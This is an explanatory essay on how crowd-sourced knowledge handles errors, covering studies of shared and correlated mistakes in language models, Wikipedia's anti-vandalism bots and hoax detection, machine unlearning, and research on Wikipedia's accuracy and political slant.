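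Abreu and colleagues varied α between 0.8 and 1, with experts who had only 1% or 10% of all the facts right. With enough experts who kept closely to their subjects, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy, and accuracy rose with α. But as the paper describes it, the program drew each expert's errors separately, so the experiment doesn't show how well selection works against misconceptions that people share. It also assumes that people write less about what they get wrong, but someone convinced that vaccines are dangerous may write about them far more often than a doctor does.

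In a third kind of transcendence, skill generalisation, the model combines facts known to different experts. One expert might write where a company has its headquarters, and another which language people speak in that city. On questions that needed two such facts, a somewhat larger model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it was right more than 60% of the time. This is an advantage of learning from many people, but it has little to do with cancelling biases, because the simulated experts in this test never wrote anything false.

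### Scattered errors and consistent ones

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compares idiosyncratic and shared errors more directly. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the data, the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

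Krestnikov then measured the correct solution's share of the combined probability of that solution and every error his program could have made. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. With random errors, the largest of the four models, which had 86 million weights, scored 59.0%, while the three smaller ones scored below 50%. With the consistent false rule, none of the four gave the correct solution more than half of the probability. Their scores ran from 43.5% to 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the false solutions being slightly shorter, which makes any text more probable.

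Voting on each problem separately could not have produced the 59%, because each problem had one correct and one incorrect solution, so the model must have learnt something from the other problems. Perhaps it learnt the correct method because that method recurs in thousands of solutions, while a random error is no help with the next problem. A consistent false rule also recurs, so the model can learn it just as well. But Krestnikov designed two experiments to confirm an explanation of this kind, and neither confirmed it.

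An exception was a different false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in each solution. Correct answers scored 55.6% against it in the largest of the four models. So consistency doesn't always protect an error, and Krestnikov can't say which features of a rule do. His paper is a single-author preprint about models that are tiny by current standards. In further tests with models of up to about 3 billion weights, correct answers scored about 55% when the errors followed no learnable pattern and about 43% when they did.

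### Mistakes that different models share

If shared errors survive training, models from different companies should often make the same mistakes, since they learn from much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, such pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

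Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more than others did. The more accurate two models were, the more often their remaining errors also matched, even when they had different makers and designs. One possible reason is that better models make fewer random errors, so the errors that remain are mainly on questions with a plausible wrong answer.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option. Chance alone can make this figure quite high when few models fail a question. If only two fail and pick at random among the three wrong options, the most popular option gets two thirds of their answers on average.

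For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model scored only about 75%, so Manrique and colleagues go too far when they conclude that majority voting doesn't help. The vote would have been a good choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. But if 15 models that are each right 75% of the time made independent errors, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. The actual vote achieved less than half of that gain over the average model.

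Correlated errors limit numerical estimates even more. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 15 small open models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as how much coffee the participants at a conference drank. They collected 2.5 million answers and split each answer's error into the model's average error on that question and the answer's deviation from that average.

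Asking one model a question 30 times is much more like asking one person 30 times than like asking a crowd. For the typical model, the average error on each question accounted for 91% of the variance, so combining 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the answers had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

Using different models helped only a little. The errors in single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 such answers count as fewer than two independent ones. Teams of five similarly accurate models had, on average, 6.6% less error than teams made up of copies of just one of the five, but did no better than a team of copies of the best one. When copies of a model saw one another's answers and revised their own, their disagreements nearly disappeared, but their average error on each question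 barely changed, much as in the Zurich experiment.

Other ways of combining answers can do better than a vote or a plain average. Douven asked 15 models for the probability of events on Manifold Markets, a forecasting site, and tested the combined forecasts on 94 questions whose outcomes came too late to be in any model's training data. The plain average had a Brier score of 0.313, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering "50%" every time.

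A formula fitted to 160 earlier questions scored 0.241. It gave the most weight to models whose errors differed from the others', and a model's accuracy hardly affected its weight. Nine of the 15 models got a negative weight, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. But the formula beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from large improvements on a few. It also needed a record of past questions with known outcomes, which nobody has for most of what people ask a chatbot.

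### Whose mistakes are they?

Models can give the same wrong answer for reasons unrelated to what the people who wrote their training data believed, so some of these shared errors may not be misconceptions picked up from those people.

Models sometimes get a question wrong because the question is faulty. Two of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian benchmark concerned a document the models didn't have, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Fortuna and Bertalanič found possible mistakes in the answer key for 5.5% of their questions, though excluding those questions had little effect on the errors the models shared.

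Models can also be related. In Kim and colleagues' data, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so the pair provides only about as much evidence as one model. Neither company had announced any connection between them.

The training method can also produce errors of its own. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that the way developers train language models would lead to false statements even if the training text contained none. If several companies use similar methods, some of the mistakes their models share may be ones nobody ever believed. Fortuna and Bertalanič say that their correlations don't identify a cause.

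Better evidence comes from comparing models' mistakes with people's. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) reports that the probabilities models assign to wrong options in multiple-choice questions correlate moderately with how often students choose those options. Small models matched the students about as well as large models did, although the small models made more mistakes. Models' errors therefore somewhat resemble people's, but this may partly reflect wrong options that are tempting in themselves, and a moderate correlation leaves room for many errors that only models or only people make.

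Direct tests of popular misconceptions have given conflicting results. Krestnikov cites TruthfulQA, a 2022 benchmark on which language models repeated common human falsehoods. More recent models did much better on a list of 50 popular myths about psychology, such as that people use only 10% of their brains. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) asked four models whether each statement was true. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model answered yes to 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 to 22% and GPT-4o to 24%. The two human results they use for comparison were 63% and 51%.

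If these models had simply taken a majority vote of the public, they would have accepted most of the myths that most people believe. Their low acceptance rates are therefore evidence against the simplest version of the worry about shared bias, but they don't show that the misconceptions are gone. Koopman and Zuccon also had each model write a passage supporting a myth, then gave it that passage along with the question. Llama 3.3 accepted 65% of the myths and Gemini 51%, but the Llama 4 model accepted only 4%.

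One explanation is that the people who write about a myth are not a random sample of those who have heard of it. Many people who write about the 10% claim do so to debunk it, so most of what is written about it could be correct even though most of the public doesn't know the truth. This would be skill selection of the kind Abreu and colleagues describe. But the companies also tune their models after the initial training and choose their sources with some care, and either could have the same effect. Koopman and Zuccon can't tell which explanation is right because most developers don't disclose their training data. They propose further training an open model, OLMo 2, on text that supports or refutes particular myths.

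## How does Wikipedia find and undo vandalism and hoaxes?

Wikipedia's editors remove false statements, whereas a vote can outnumber scattered errors but still counts them. Suppose someone changes the date of the Battle of Waterloo from 1815 to 1915. Once another editor reverts the change, readers see 1815 again, and the false date remains only in the page history.

Wikipedia's editors call an edit vandalism if its author meant to damage the page. They count hoaxes as a less obvious kind of vandalism, in which the author invents a fact or a whole article and tries to make it look real. Wikipedia depends on people and programs that check edits one at a time, even though vandalism of either kind is often the work of one person, whom a large pool of contributors should easily outweigh.

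### What happens to a bad edit

Staff at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that supports Wikipedia, sort the checks on edits by speed in *Explore activity at different levels of patrolling on Wikipedia* (2025). Suppose a schoolboy replaces the opening of an article about a river with an insult. Before publishing his edit, the software compares it with edit filters, which are rules against familiar kinds of vandalism and spam. According to *Wichtige Fragen*, a set of research notes on the subject, a filter can block the edit, warn its author, or just tag it for others to review. The rules are crude, so a new insult may well get through.

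A bot (a program that edits automatically) may revert a vandal's edit within seconds. If no bot does, an editor may see it in the list of recent changes or on her watchlist of chosen pages. Tools such as Huggle help editors review recent edits quickly and undo one with a click. Editors who patrol this way often act within minutes. Any vandalism they miss stays until someone notices it, which can take days or, more rarely, years.

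Some editions also delay showing edits to readers. German Wikipedia does this for nearly all its articles, according to The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors. English Wikipedia hides only certain edits until an administrator or an editor with reviewing rights accepts them.

### How ClueBot NG chooses what to revert

The bot ClueBot NG has checked edits to English Wikipedia for vandalism since late 2010. Its volunteer developers trained it on past edits that people had labelled as vandalism or as constructive. The bot computes a set of measurements for each new edit, one of which reflects how often the edit's words appear in known vandalism. A neural network combines the measurements into a score, and the bot reverts the edit if the score is above a threshold.

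To set the threshold, the developers first choose the largest share of constructive edits they will let the bot wrongly revert. They then run it on labelled edits that it didn't learn from and pick the lowest threshold that stays within that limit. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot catches about 55% of vandalism with a limit of 0.25% and about 40% with a limit of 0.1%.

Suppose 100,000 edits include 5,000 acts of vandalism. At the 0.25% limit, the bot reverts 2,750 acts of vandalism and about 238 good edits. At the 0.1% limit, it reverts 2,000 acts of vandalism and 95 good edits. Lowering the limit saves about 143 good edits but leaves 750 more acts of vandalism for people to find. In a debate during the bot's trial in November 2010, one of its developers defended the 0.25% limit as "an acceptable price for eliminating over 50% of vandalism". The bot's operators later switched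 to 0.1%.

Even then, 4.5% of the bot's reverts in this example are mistakes, because there are so many more good edits than bad ones.

A program that only ranks edits for human patrollers can use a much lower threshold, since they can read and dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds. The Foundation built such a system, called ORES, in 2015. With one example threshold in its *More/better model information and threshold optimizations*, patrollers could skip 74% of all edits and still see about 91% of the damaging ones.

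Only nine Wikipedia projects had bots like ClueBot NG, so the Foundation built Automoderator, which any edition can adopt. A model estimates how likely each edit is to need reverting, and Automoderator reverts those that score above a threshold chosen by the edition's administrators. For the multilingual model, the Foundation recommends starting with a high threshold, such as 0.99, then lowering it while checking for mistakes. Chris Albon, who worked on such tools at the Foundation, recalled in a talk that Turkish Wikipedia chose about 0.985. On Spanish Wikipedia, Automoderator has replaced the volunteers' own bot.

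A threshold that suits one edition of Wikipedia may not suit another. In *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*, Foundation staff tested a threshold of 0.87 on a week of edits to Simple English Wikipedia in early 2026. They had estimated that about 1% of reverts at this threshold would be mistakes. Automoderator would have reverted about 582 of 4,508 edits, while the existing bot had reverted about 32. People and bots together had reverted only 509, so at least 73 of Automoderator's reverts would have removed edits that everyone else had left alone. A staff member concluded that the threshold, which came from an analysis of Indonesian Wikipedia, was probably wrong for Simple English Wikipedia.

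The bots' true error rates are unknown, so the Foundation estimates them from the share of a bot's reverts that someone other than the original editor undoes. The existing bot on Simple English Wikipedia had a rate of 6.2%, or about two of its 32 reverts. A Romanian bot that uses the same model with a threshold of 0.95 had a rate of 1.7%, though a volunteer familiar with that edition believed the real figure was much higher. This method misses wrongful reverts that nobody undoes. Counting all reversals, including those by the original editor, can overstate the error rate. Earlier Foundation data showed that about 10% of bots' reverts were reversed, but some of those reversals may be vandals restoring their own work.

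### How much damage readers see

A slow revert matters less if nobody is reading the page, so Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, estimated how often people viewed damaged pages. They combined English Wikipedia's edit history from September 2002 to October 2006 with estimates of each article's traffic. They counted a version as damaged if an editor or bot later restored an earlier one and left a comment that suggested the revert was repairing damage.

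By this measure, 0.37% of views over the whole period were of damaged pages. In October 2006 the figure was 0.67%, or about one view in 150. The rate roughly doubled every year until the middle of 2006, partly because editors began labelling their repairs more clearly, then fell when bots came into wide use.

Editors and bots repaired 42% of the 2.1 million incidents within an estimated one view, so these had essentially no effect on readers. But 11% lasted more than 100 views. In January 2006 someone deleted the entire text of the article "Message", which people edited about once every 19 days, and it stayed blank for 35 hours and about 120,000 views. Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people read an article and how often they edit it, so a popular article doesn't necessarily have many editors to repair it.

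Repairs could also be incomplete. Someone replaced the introduction to an article about the actor Daniel Baldwin with a false story that he was a college student and a liar. Another editor deleted the story the next day but forgot to put the real introduction back. Several more people edited the article over three months before someone restored the introduction.

To check their method, Priedhorsky and colleagues had three judges examine 676 reverted versions. The method found 62% of the versions that most judges considered damaged, and 77% of the versions it flagged were damaged. These figures imply that about a quarter more of the reverted versions were damaged than the method counted.

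The method can't count damage that nobody repaired. Among the incidents that the judges classified, 53% contained nonsense, 28% contained something offensive and 20% contained misinformation. Any reader can spot gibberish, but a reader has to know the right date to notice a wrong one. Misinformation may therefore make up a larger share of all damage than of the damage that editors found.

In 2009, The Signpost published a smaller study by an editor named Cobb, which measured how long vandalism lasted instead of counting views. He took 100 random articles and searched each one's history for the most recent clear case of vandalism. Half of the corrected cases were fixed within four minutes. Two others were still uncorrected when he found them.

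Cobb's sample of 100 articles contained only 25 acts of vandalism, 23 of which had been corrected. The median duration was five minutes, if the two uncorrected cases are counted as longer than all the others. The mean for the 23 corrected cases was about five days, almost entirely because one lasted 106 days. Cobb's estimate that 10% of vandalism lasts for months or years is based on that case and the two uncorrected ones.

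Other editors pointed out two problems with Cobb's sampling. Choosing articles at random gives a rarely vandalised page as much weight as one that is vandalised daily and closely watched, which probably makes the repair times too long. Looking only at the latest incident can miss an older, subtler one, which makes them too short. Cobb did notice that some vandals made subtle changes, such as misspelling an obscure name or moving an event to another plausible place, apparently to see how long the changes would last.

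In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG stopped working four times, for days or weeks each time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these outages to test how much the bot contributes. Ordinary editors didn't cause the outages, so comparing periods with and without the bot comes close to an experiment. Without it, bad edits took almost twice as long to revert. Editors at first reverted a significantly smaller share of the edits from those periods, but they eventually dealt with them too. So people could do most of the bot's work without it, but much more slowly.

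### Hoaxes that last

Inventing an entire article takes more effort than writing an insult, but a careful hoax is harder to notice. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 articles that editors of English Wikipedia had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. Trusted editors check new articles in a process called patrolling, and they check 80% of them within an hour.

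Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of this check. Flagging then slowed sharply, with the total reaching 92% after a day, 94% after a week and 96% after a month. About one in a hundred hoaxes lasted more than a year. A hoax that got through the first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year.

The hoaxes that lasted at least a week had a median of three views a day, but 24 of the hoaxes in the study had more than 10,000 views in total. One article described an invented war called the Bicholim conflict. Editors gave the article "good article" status, a mark of quality, which it kept for about five years before someone exposed the hoax in 2012. Another article described an invented Aboriginal Australian god, Jar'Edo Wens. At least one non-fiction book listed him as real before editors discovered the hoax in 2015.

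These figures make Wikipedia look somewhat better than it is, because they leave out hoaxes nobody had found. Kumar and colleagues found some of these by running their program on Wikipedia's revision history. They also studied only whole articles, because Wikipedia has no label for a single false sentence in an otherwise genuine article.

Some hoaxes may last because they are hard to recognize from the article alone. Kumar and colleagues showed people pairs of articles, one real and one invented, and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web or following links. The participants were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program the researchers had trained was right 86% of the time. People tended to trust articles with the usual boxes, links and formatting. The program also used clues from outside the article, such as how often other articles had mentioned its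 subject before the article was created, and what else its author had edited. Many hoaxers had registered an account just to create the hoax.

Even those clues can mislead. Some hoaxes had a few mentions in other articles, but anonymous users had often added them shortly before the hoaxes appeared. Kumar and colleagues suspect that these users were the hoaxers.

### Recent elections

Data from 2024 show the same contrast between obvious and subtle edits. *Essential work* (XiaoXiao-WMF, 2024), a Wikimedia Foundation project, examined 142,538 edits to more than a thousand English Wikipedia articles related to the US election. Editors and bots reverted 9.5% of them. Half of these reverts came within about 92 minutes, but a quarter took more than 19 hours. The Foundation's model classed only 753 edits as high-risk. Editors and bots reverted 77% of those, half of them in under two minutes.

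This comparison somewhat favours the system, because the model learnt from edits that people had reverted. An edit scores high if it looks like something patrollers already recognise, so they deal with it quickly, as expected. The analyst looked at some of the 23% that nobody reverted and found that later edits had partly or completely removed the text.

Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial governance under pressure*, studied American politicians' pages during the same election and read more than 1,700 of the edits. Only about 1% of the edits they classified contained overt misinformation. Most of those cases involved biased wording, and fewer involved false facts. Editors reacted quickly to high-risk edits, but lower-risk problems could stay for long periods. A program, or a patroller who shares the slant, may treat biased wording as an ordinary edit, and faster reverting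 doesn't solve that problem.

In *Stats for election-related articles and edits (EU / India)* (2025), the Foundation repeated its count for elections in India and the European Union. The table shows what happened to edits the model classed as low-quality.

| Language and election | Low-quality edits | Reverted | Median time to revert | Reverts by bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, India | 303 | 82% | 3 minutes | Yes |
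| Hindi, India | 121 | 69% | 2 hours | None |
| Marathi, India | 36 | 64% | 1–2 hours | None |
| English, EU | 90 | 79% | 1–2 minutes | Yes |
| French, EU | 38 | 82% | 1–2 minutes | Yes |
| Italian, EU | 29 | 62% | 5–6 minutes | None |
| Spanish, EU | 94 | 83% | 30 seconds | Yes |
| Romanian, EU | 8 | 100% | 25 seconds | Yes |

The analyst suggests that repairs in Hindi, Marathi and Italian could be slower and less complete because of a lack of bots. But ClueBot NG reverted only 10% of the low-quality edits in the English articles about India, which is too few to explain the difference between three minutes and two hours. English Wikipedia also has far more editors, and probably more of them awake at any hour. Some of the counts are also very small.

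### Machine-written articles

A hoaxer once had to learn how Wikipedia articles look, but a chatbot can now imitate them in seconds. This is worrying because people in Kumar and colleagues' experiment trusted good formatting too readily. Most people who submit chatbot-written text are probably not trying to deceive anyone, but false references create the same problem for patrollers either way.

The clearest signs of chatbot use appear only when users are careless. Beutler Ink (2025), an agency that writes about Wikipedia for its clients, mentions made-up links, wrong authors and drafts that still contain a chatbot's "Here is your article on". Evidence about finished articles is less direct. A Wikimedia research newsletter, which Willison (2025) quotes, described a paper that found the words "crucial" and "additionally" becoming more common on Wikipedia. Earlier research had found that ChatGPT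 favours both. This suggests that editors use chatbots, but doesn't show whether the resulting sentences are true.

On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a policy against using language models to write or rewrite articles. The vote was 40 to 2, according to Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that administrators were receiving more and more reports about AI-generated text and that editors could not keep up. The previous rule covered only new articles written from scratch, as Adair (2026) explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Editors may still use a model to suggest small corrections to their own writing if they check the result and the model adds no content of its own. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) notes a second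 exception for translating articles.

The policy lets patrollers remove machine-written text without first disproving each claim in it, which could save them a lot of time. But they still have to recognise the text as machine-written, and the ban doesn't help when a draft reads like a person's work.

### The cost to newcomers

Tools that make it easy to remove an insult also make it easy to remove a beginner's honest mistake. Halfaker and colleagues (2013), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, identified strict quality control and the algorithmic tools editors use to reject contributions as key causes of a fall in the share of newcomers who stay. They found that the share of newcomers who made useful or well-meant edits had not changed since 2006. But more of these newcomers had edits reverted in their first session, according to a summary in Governance across Borders'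 *Algorithmic bureaucracy as an explanation for Wikipedia's editor decline* (2013).

According to MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence Aims to Make Wikipedia Friendlier and Better* (2015), English Wikipedia had about 30,000 active editors by 2015, 40% fewer than eight years earlier. Newcomers could have their first contribution removed without explanation for breaking a rule they had never heard of. Halfaker, who led the work on ORES, designed it partly to address this problem. It gives separate scores for whether an edit is damaging and whether its author seems to have meant well, so a tool can suggest sending a message along with the revert.

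Halfaker and colleagues only observed editors, so they can't rule out every other reason for leaving. The Foundation's 2024 analysis has the same limitation. It found that, among newcomers who edited articles on US topics, those who kept editing into a second month had fewer of their early edits reverted than those who stopped. Being reverted may have driven the others away, or people with little interest in Wikipedia may have made worse edits and would have left anyway.

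If reverts do drive people away, patrolling affects which editors stay as well as how many. When a newcomer who knows about a neglected subject but not about citation templates leaves, Wikipedia loses her knowledge, and the remaining editors are a less varied group.

### Removing an edit instead of averaging it

If Wikipedia's software took the mean of everyone's date for the Battle of Waterloo, 99 people who wrote 1815 and one vandal who wrote 1915 would produce 1816. A median or majority vote would give the right year, but only while the vandals were outnumbered. Reverting needs only one person who knows the date to look at the page and undo the change, as long as nobody insists on changing it back. An article with ten editors can therefore recover from an attack by twenty schoolchildren.

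A patroller has to find a damaging edit before she can undo it. Priedhorsky and colleagues calculated that if one person spent 30 seconds checking each of English Wikipedia's 280,000 daily edits, the work would take 28,000 people five minutes a day. Scoring edits so that patrollers could skip about 74% of them would reduce that to roughly 7,000 people. Undoing an edit is easier, because the page history lets her do it with one click. If restoring a page took as long as writing it, vandals would have a large advantage.

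The public history also shows which account or internet address made each edit. A patroller who finds one false date can look through every other edit from the same account or address. Without that record, she would have to recheck every fact on the page.

Persistent vandals can restore their edits as easily as others can remove them, so Wikipedia also depends on administrators, who have the power to block accounts and limit who may edit a page, known as protecting it. The Foundation found that protection of articles related to the 2024 US election was increasing during the campaign. A few very active editors also shape much of what readers see, even without formal powers. Priedhorsky and colleagues estimated that the most active 0.1% of registered editors had written 44% of the words people viewed, counting each word every time someone opened the page.

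Reverting replaces the bias of whoever made a bad edit with the judgement of whoever removes it. If the patroller is wrong, a correct contribution disappears, whereas averaging would have given it a small weight. A group of editors with a shared or coordinated bias can also revert accurate edits if it controls a page.

### Undoing a contribution to a trained model

A language model's weights have no page history. During training, each batch of text slightly changes a very large number of weights, and the size and direction of each change depend on the weights that earlier batches produced. One contributor's text therefore affects how the model learns from all later text. Subtracting the change it caused at the time wouldn't produce the model that training without it would have produced.

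This difficulty doesn't arise with an ordinary mean. If 1,000 ratings have a mean of 4 and the developer learns that one of them, a 0, was malicious, she can subtract it from the total of 4,000 and divide by 999 to get a corrected mean of 4.004. She needs only the number of ratings, their mean and the rating to remove.

Developers can keep copies of their training text and ratings, so a record of a contribution may exist outside the model's weights. The surest way to remove the contribution's influence is to delete it from that copy and retrain the model from scratch. For a large model, this takes so much computing that it would rarely make sense for one bad web page. A developer can reduce the computing by splitting the data among several separate models and combining their answers, since she then has to retrain only the model that used the bad page. But each model learns from less text,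 which is a serious drawback because language models need so much of it.

Bad ratings are easier to deal with than bad web pages because preference tuning comes after pretraining and uses much less data. The developer can restore the weights saved before tuning, then tune again without the suspect ratings. This is the closest equivalent of a revert, although restoring the old weights also discards what the model learnt from everyone else's ratings until the developer repeats the tuning.

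She also has to know which contributions to remove. Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example influenced a particular answer, typically by approximating how the model would have differed without that example. For large models, these estimates take a lot of computation and can be unreliable. OLMoTrace, a simpler tool released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2025, searches the training text of the institute's open OLMo models for passages that match an answer word for word. A match shows that the phrase was in the training text, but not that the passage caused the answer. Outsiders can't run this search on a model whose developer keeps its training data secret.

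Machine unlearning is an attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, by adjusting its weights instead of fully retraining it. As of 2025 and 2026, such methods can often stop a model from repeating a particular fact or passage in ordinary use. But researchers have repeatedly recovered the supposedly removed material by prompting the model differently or training it briefly on related text, which suggests that the methods often hide information without removing it. They can also worsen the model's answers on related subjects. They are even less suited to removing a slant than a fact, because a slant may affect thousands of answers without appearing in any single passage the developer could identify.

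Wikipedia can publish most edits before checking them because editors can revert the bad ones later. An AI developer has much more reason to check contributions before training, because even a prompt revert may come too late for her. If she copies an article during the few minutes when it says that Waterloo took place in 1915, her copy will still have the error after an editor corrects the article.

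## Does more editing make Wikipedia accurate and balanced?

Editors who patrol Wikipedia remove what they recognise as wrong. A mistake that every reader of a page believes will stay there, as will a slant that its regular editors share. To measure how much of either remains, researchers need to compare Wikipedia with an outside source, such as another encyclopedia, a textbook or politicians' speeches.

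### Checking the facts

The best-known comparison dates from 2005, when Wikipedia was four years old. For *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, Giles (2005) and the news staff of the journal Nature sent experts pairs of science articles, one from Wikipedia and one from Encyclopaedia Britannica, without telling them which was which. In the 42 usable reviews, the experts found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per Wikipedia article and three per Britannica article. They found only four serious errors in each encyclopedia, such as misunderstandings of important concepts.

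Britannica's publisher replied in March 2006 with *Fatally Flawed*, which argued that many of the supposed errors were not errors, and that Nature had sent some reviewers only extracts from Britannica's articles, or text from its yearbook. It also pointed out that Wikipedia had about a third more mistakes even by Nature's count, although Nature had presented the two as close. Nature refused to retract the article, saying that any mistakes the reviewers made should have affected both encyclopedias equally because they didn't know which text was which.

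That answers the complaint about the reviewers better than the one about the extracts. A reviewer who sees only part of an article will report omissions that the whole article doesn't have, even if she doesn't know its source. If this happened mainly with Britannica's articles, the real gap was wider than Nature reported. The comparison also covered only science, where most questions have agreed answers.

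Later checks suggest that Wikipedia's gaps are a bigger problem than its false statements. *Accuracy and completeness of drug information in Wikipedia* (Kräenbring et al., 2014) compared articles on 100 drugs with pharmacology textbooks. The articles agreed with the textbooks 99.7% of the time but covered only 83.8% of the information in them. *Wikipedia as a Data Source for Political Scientists* (Brown, 2011) reviewed thousands of articles on American candidates, elections and officeholders, and found that they were almost always accurate but that omissions were very common, especially on older and more obscure subjects.

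Hasty and colleagues (2014), however, checked ten Wikipedia articles on costly medical conditions against peer-reviewed research and concluded that most contained many errors. This is a harder test than agreement with a textbook, because individual papers often contradict one another.

### Measuring slant from politicians' phrases

Checking an article about abortion or taxation against a textbook can't settle whether it is balanced, so *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) uses a measure that doesn't require knowing the truth. The measure is adapted from the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, who identified 1,000 phrases that members of one party in the US Congress used much more than members of the other. For example, Republicans tended to call a tax on inherited wealth the "death tax", while Democrats called it the "estate tax". Some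 phrases differ more in subject than in wording, such as "civil rights" for Democrats and "border security" for Republicans.

Greenstein and Zhu used these phrases to calculate a slant for each article, which is negative if the article's language resembles Democrats' and positive if it resembles Republicans'. An article's bias is the size of its slant, ignoring the sign. Two articles with slants of −0.3 and +0.3 therefore have an average slant of zero but an average bias of 0.3.

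In June 2012 the researchers matched 3,918 Wikipedia articles on American politics with Britannica articles on the same subjects. They did this because an article about border policing will contain more Republican phrases than one about civil rights marches, whoever writes it. Both encyclopedias leaned towards the Democrats on average. Wikipedia leaned further and was also more biased. However, their slants differed significantly in only four of 23 subject categories, with Wikipedia more Democratic on civil rights, corporations and government, and more Republican on immigration.

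Much of the difference came from length. Wikipedia's articles averaged 4,113 words and Britannica's 1,778, so Wikipedia's had more chances to contain a party's phrase. Per word, Wikipedia was less biased than Britannica, but by a barely meaningful amount.

Articles that editors had revised more often were more neutral. *Do Experts or Collective Intelligence Write with More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2014), an earlier version of the research, found no difference in neutrality from Britannica in the quarter of articles with the most revisions, but the typical article still differed considerably. The average article in the sample had 1,924 revisions by 839 people, so reaching Britannica's level of neutrality this way takes a lot of work.

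Revisions can also make an article longer, and longer articles tend to be more biased. In Greenstein and Zhu's results, doubling the number of revisions went with a fall in bias of 0.01, while doubling the length went with a rise of 0.02. On those figures, an article that doubled in both would end up slightly more biased. This could easily happen, because Wikipedia's editors often settle a dispute by adding the other side's view instead of cutting anything.

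A heavily revised Wikipedia article that matches Britannica may be neutral or may share Britannica's slant, since neither encyclopedia is a standard of truth. In the parcel example, too, the guesses alone couldn't reveal an error that everyone shared. Zero on the scale is a point between the vocabularies of two American parties rather than a measure of truth. If one party is right about something, an article that adopts its terms will still score as biased.

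The design also can't prove that revising an article makes it more neutral, because subjects that attract thousands of edits differ from those that don't. Greenstein and Zhu did rule out one alternative explanation, that Britannica's writers had changed their articles in response to Wikipedia. They repeated the analysis with the 2,855 articles that were already in Britannica's 2001 edition and got similar results.

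### Editors who disagree about politics

Who edits an article may matter as much as how many times it is revised. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017, published in a journal in 2019), Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues studied about 230,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They inferred each editor's politics from how much text that editor had added to articles about American liberalism and American conservatism. Scores ran from −1 for people who wrote only about liberalism to +1 for those who wrote only about conservatism, and people who had written little about either scored near zero. They measured the polarisation of an article's team of editors as the variance of the members' scores.

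Articles by more polarised teams had higher quality grades in all three fields. A one-unit increase in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 in politics, and by about 2 in social issues and science. One unit is the difference between a team whose members all have the same score and a team split evenly between the two extremes. But the variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. By the same formula, a difference of that size between two teams would raise the odds by about 12% in politics and 3% in the other fields.

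The two sides also needed to be fairly balanced, because quality fell as a team's average score moved away from zero in either direction. Polarised teams argued at greater length on discussion pages but made fewer toxic comments. They also discussed a narrower range of subjects and cited Wikipedia's policies more often, such as the one requiring a neutral point of view. Shi and colleagues think such rules help opponents work together. If so, mixing people with opposing views may improve a pool of ratings much less, because its contributors never have to agree.

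Among articles of the same length with the same number of edits, those with more editors tended to have lower grades. Length, edits and editors usually increase together, so their effects are hard to separate, but this result doesn't support the idea that having more editors is enough to improve an article.

Several parts of this evidence are weak. Among 28 Americans in a survey, the inferred scores had a correlation of only 0.35 with party identification. A program graded each article's quality from its content, without judging whether the article was true or fair. The researchers allowed for length and activity, but prominent subjects may still attract both good writers and people from every side.

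### Who edits, and which sources count

Nearly anyone can edit Wikipedia, but its editors are not a random sample of its readers. Surveys by the Wikimedia Foundation have repeatedly found that women make up less than a fifth of contributors. A few people also write most of the text. Greenstein and Zhu cite a study of the article on the 2007 Virginia Tech massacre, in which the most active 10% of contributors wrote more than 60% of the content and 69% of contributors edited only once or twice.

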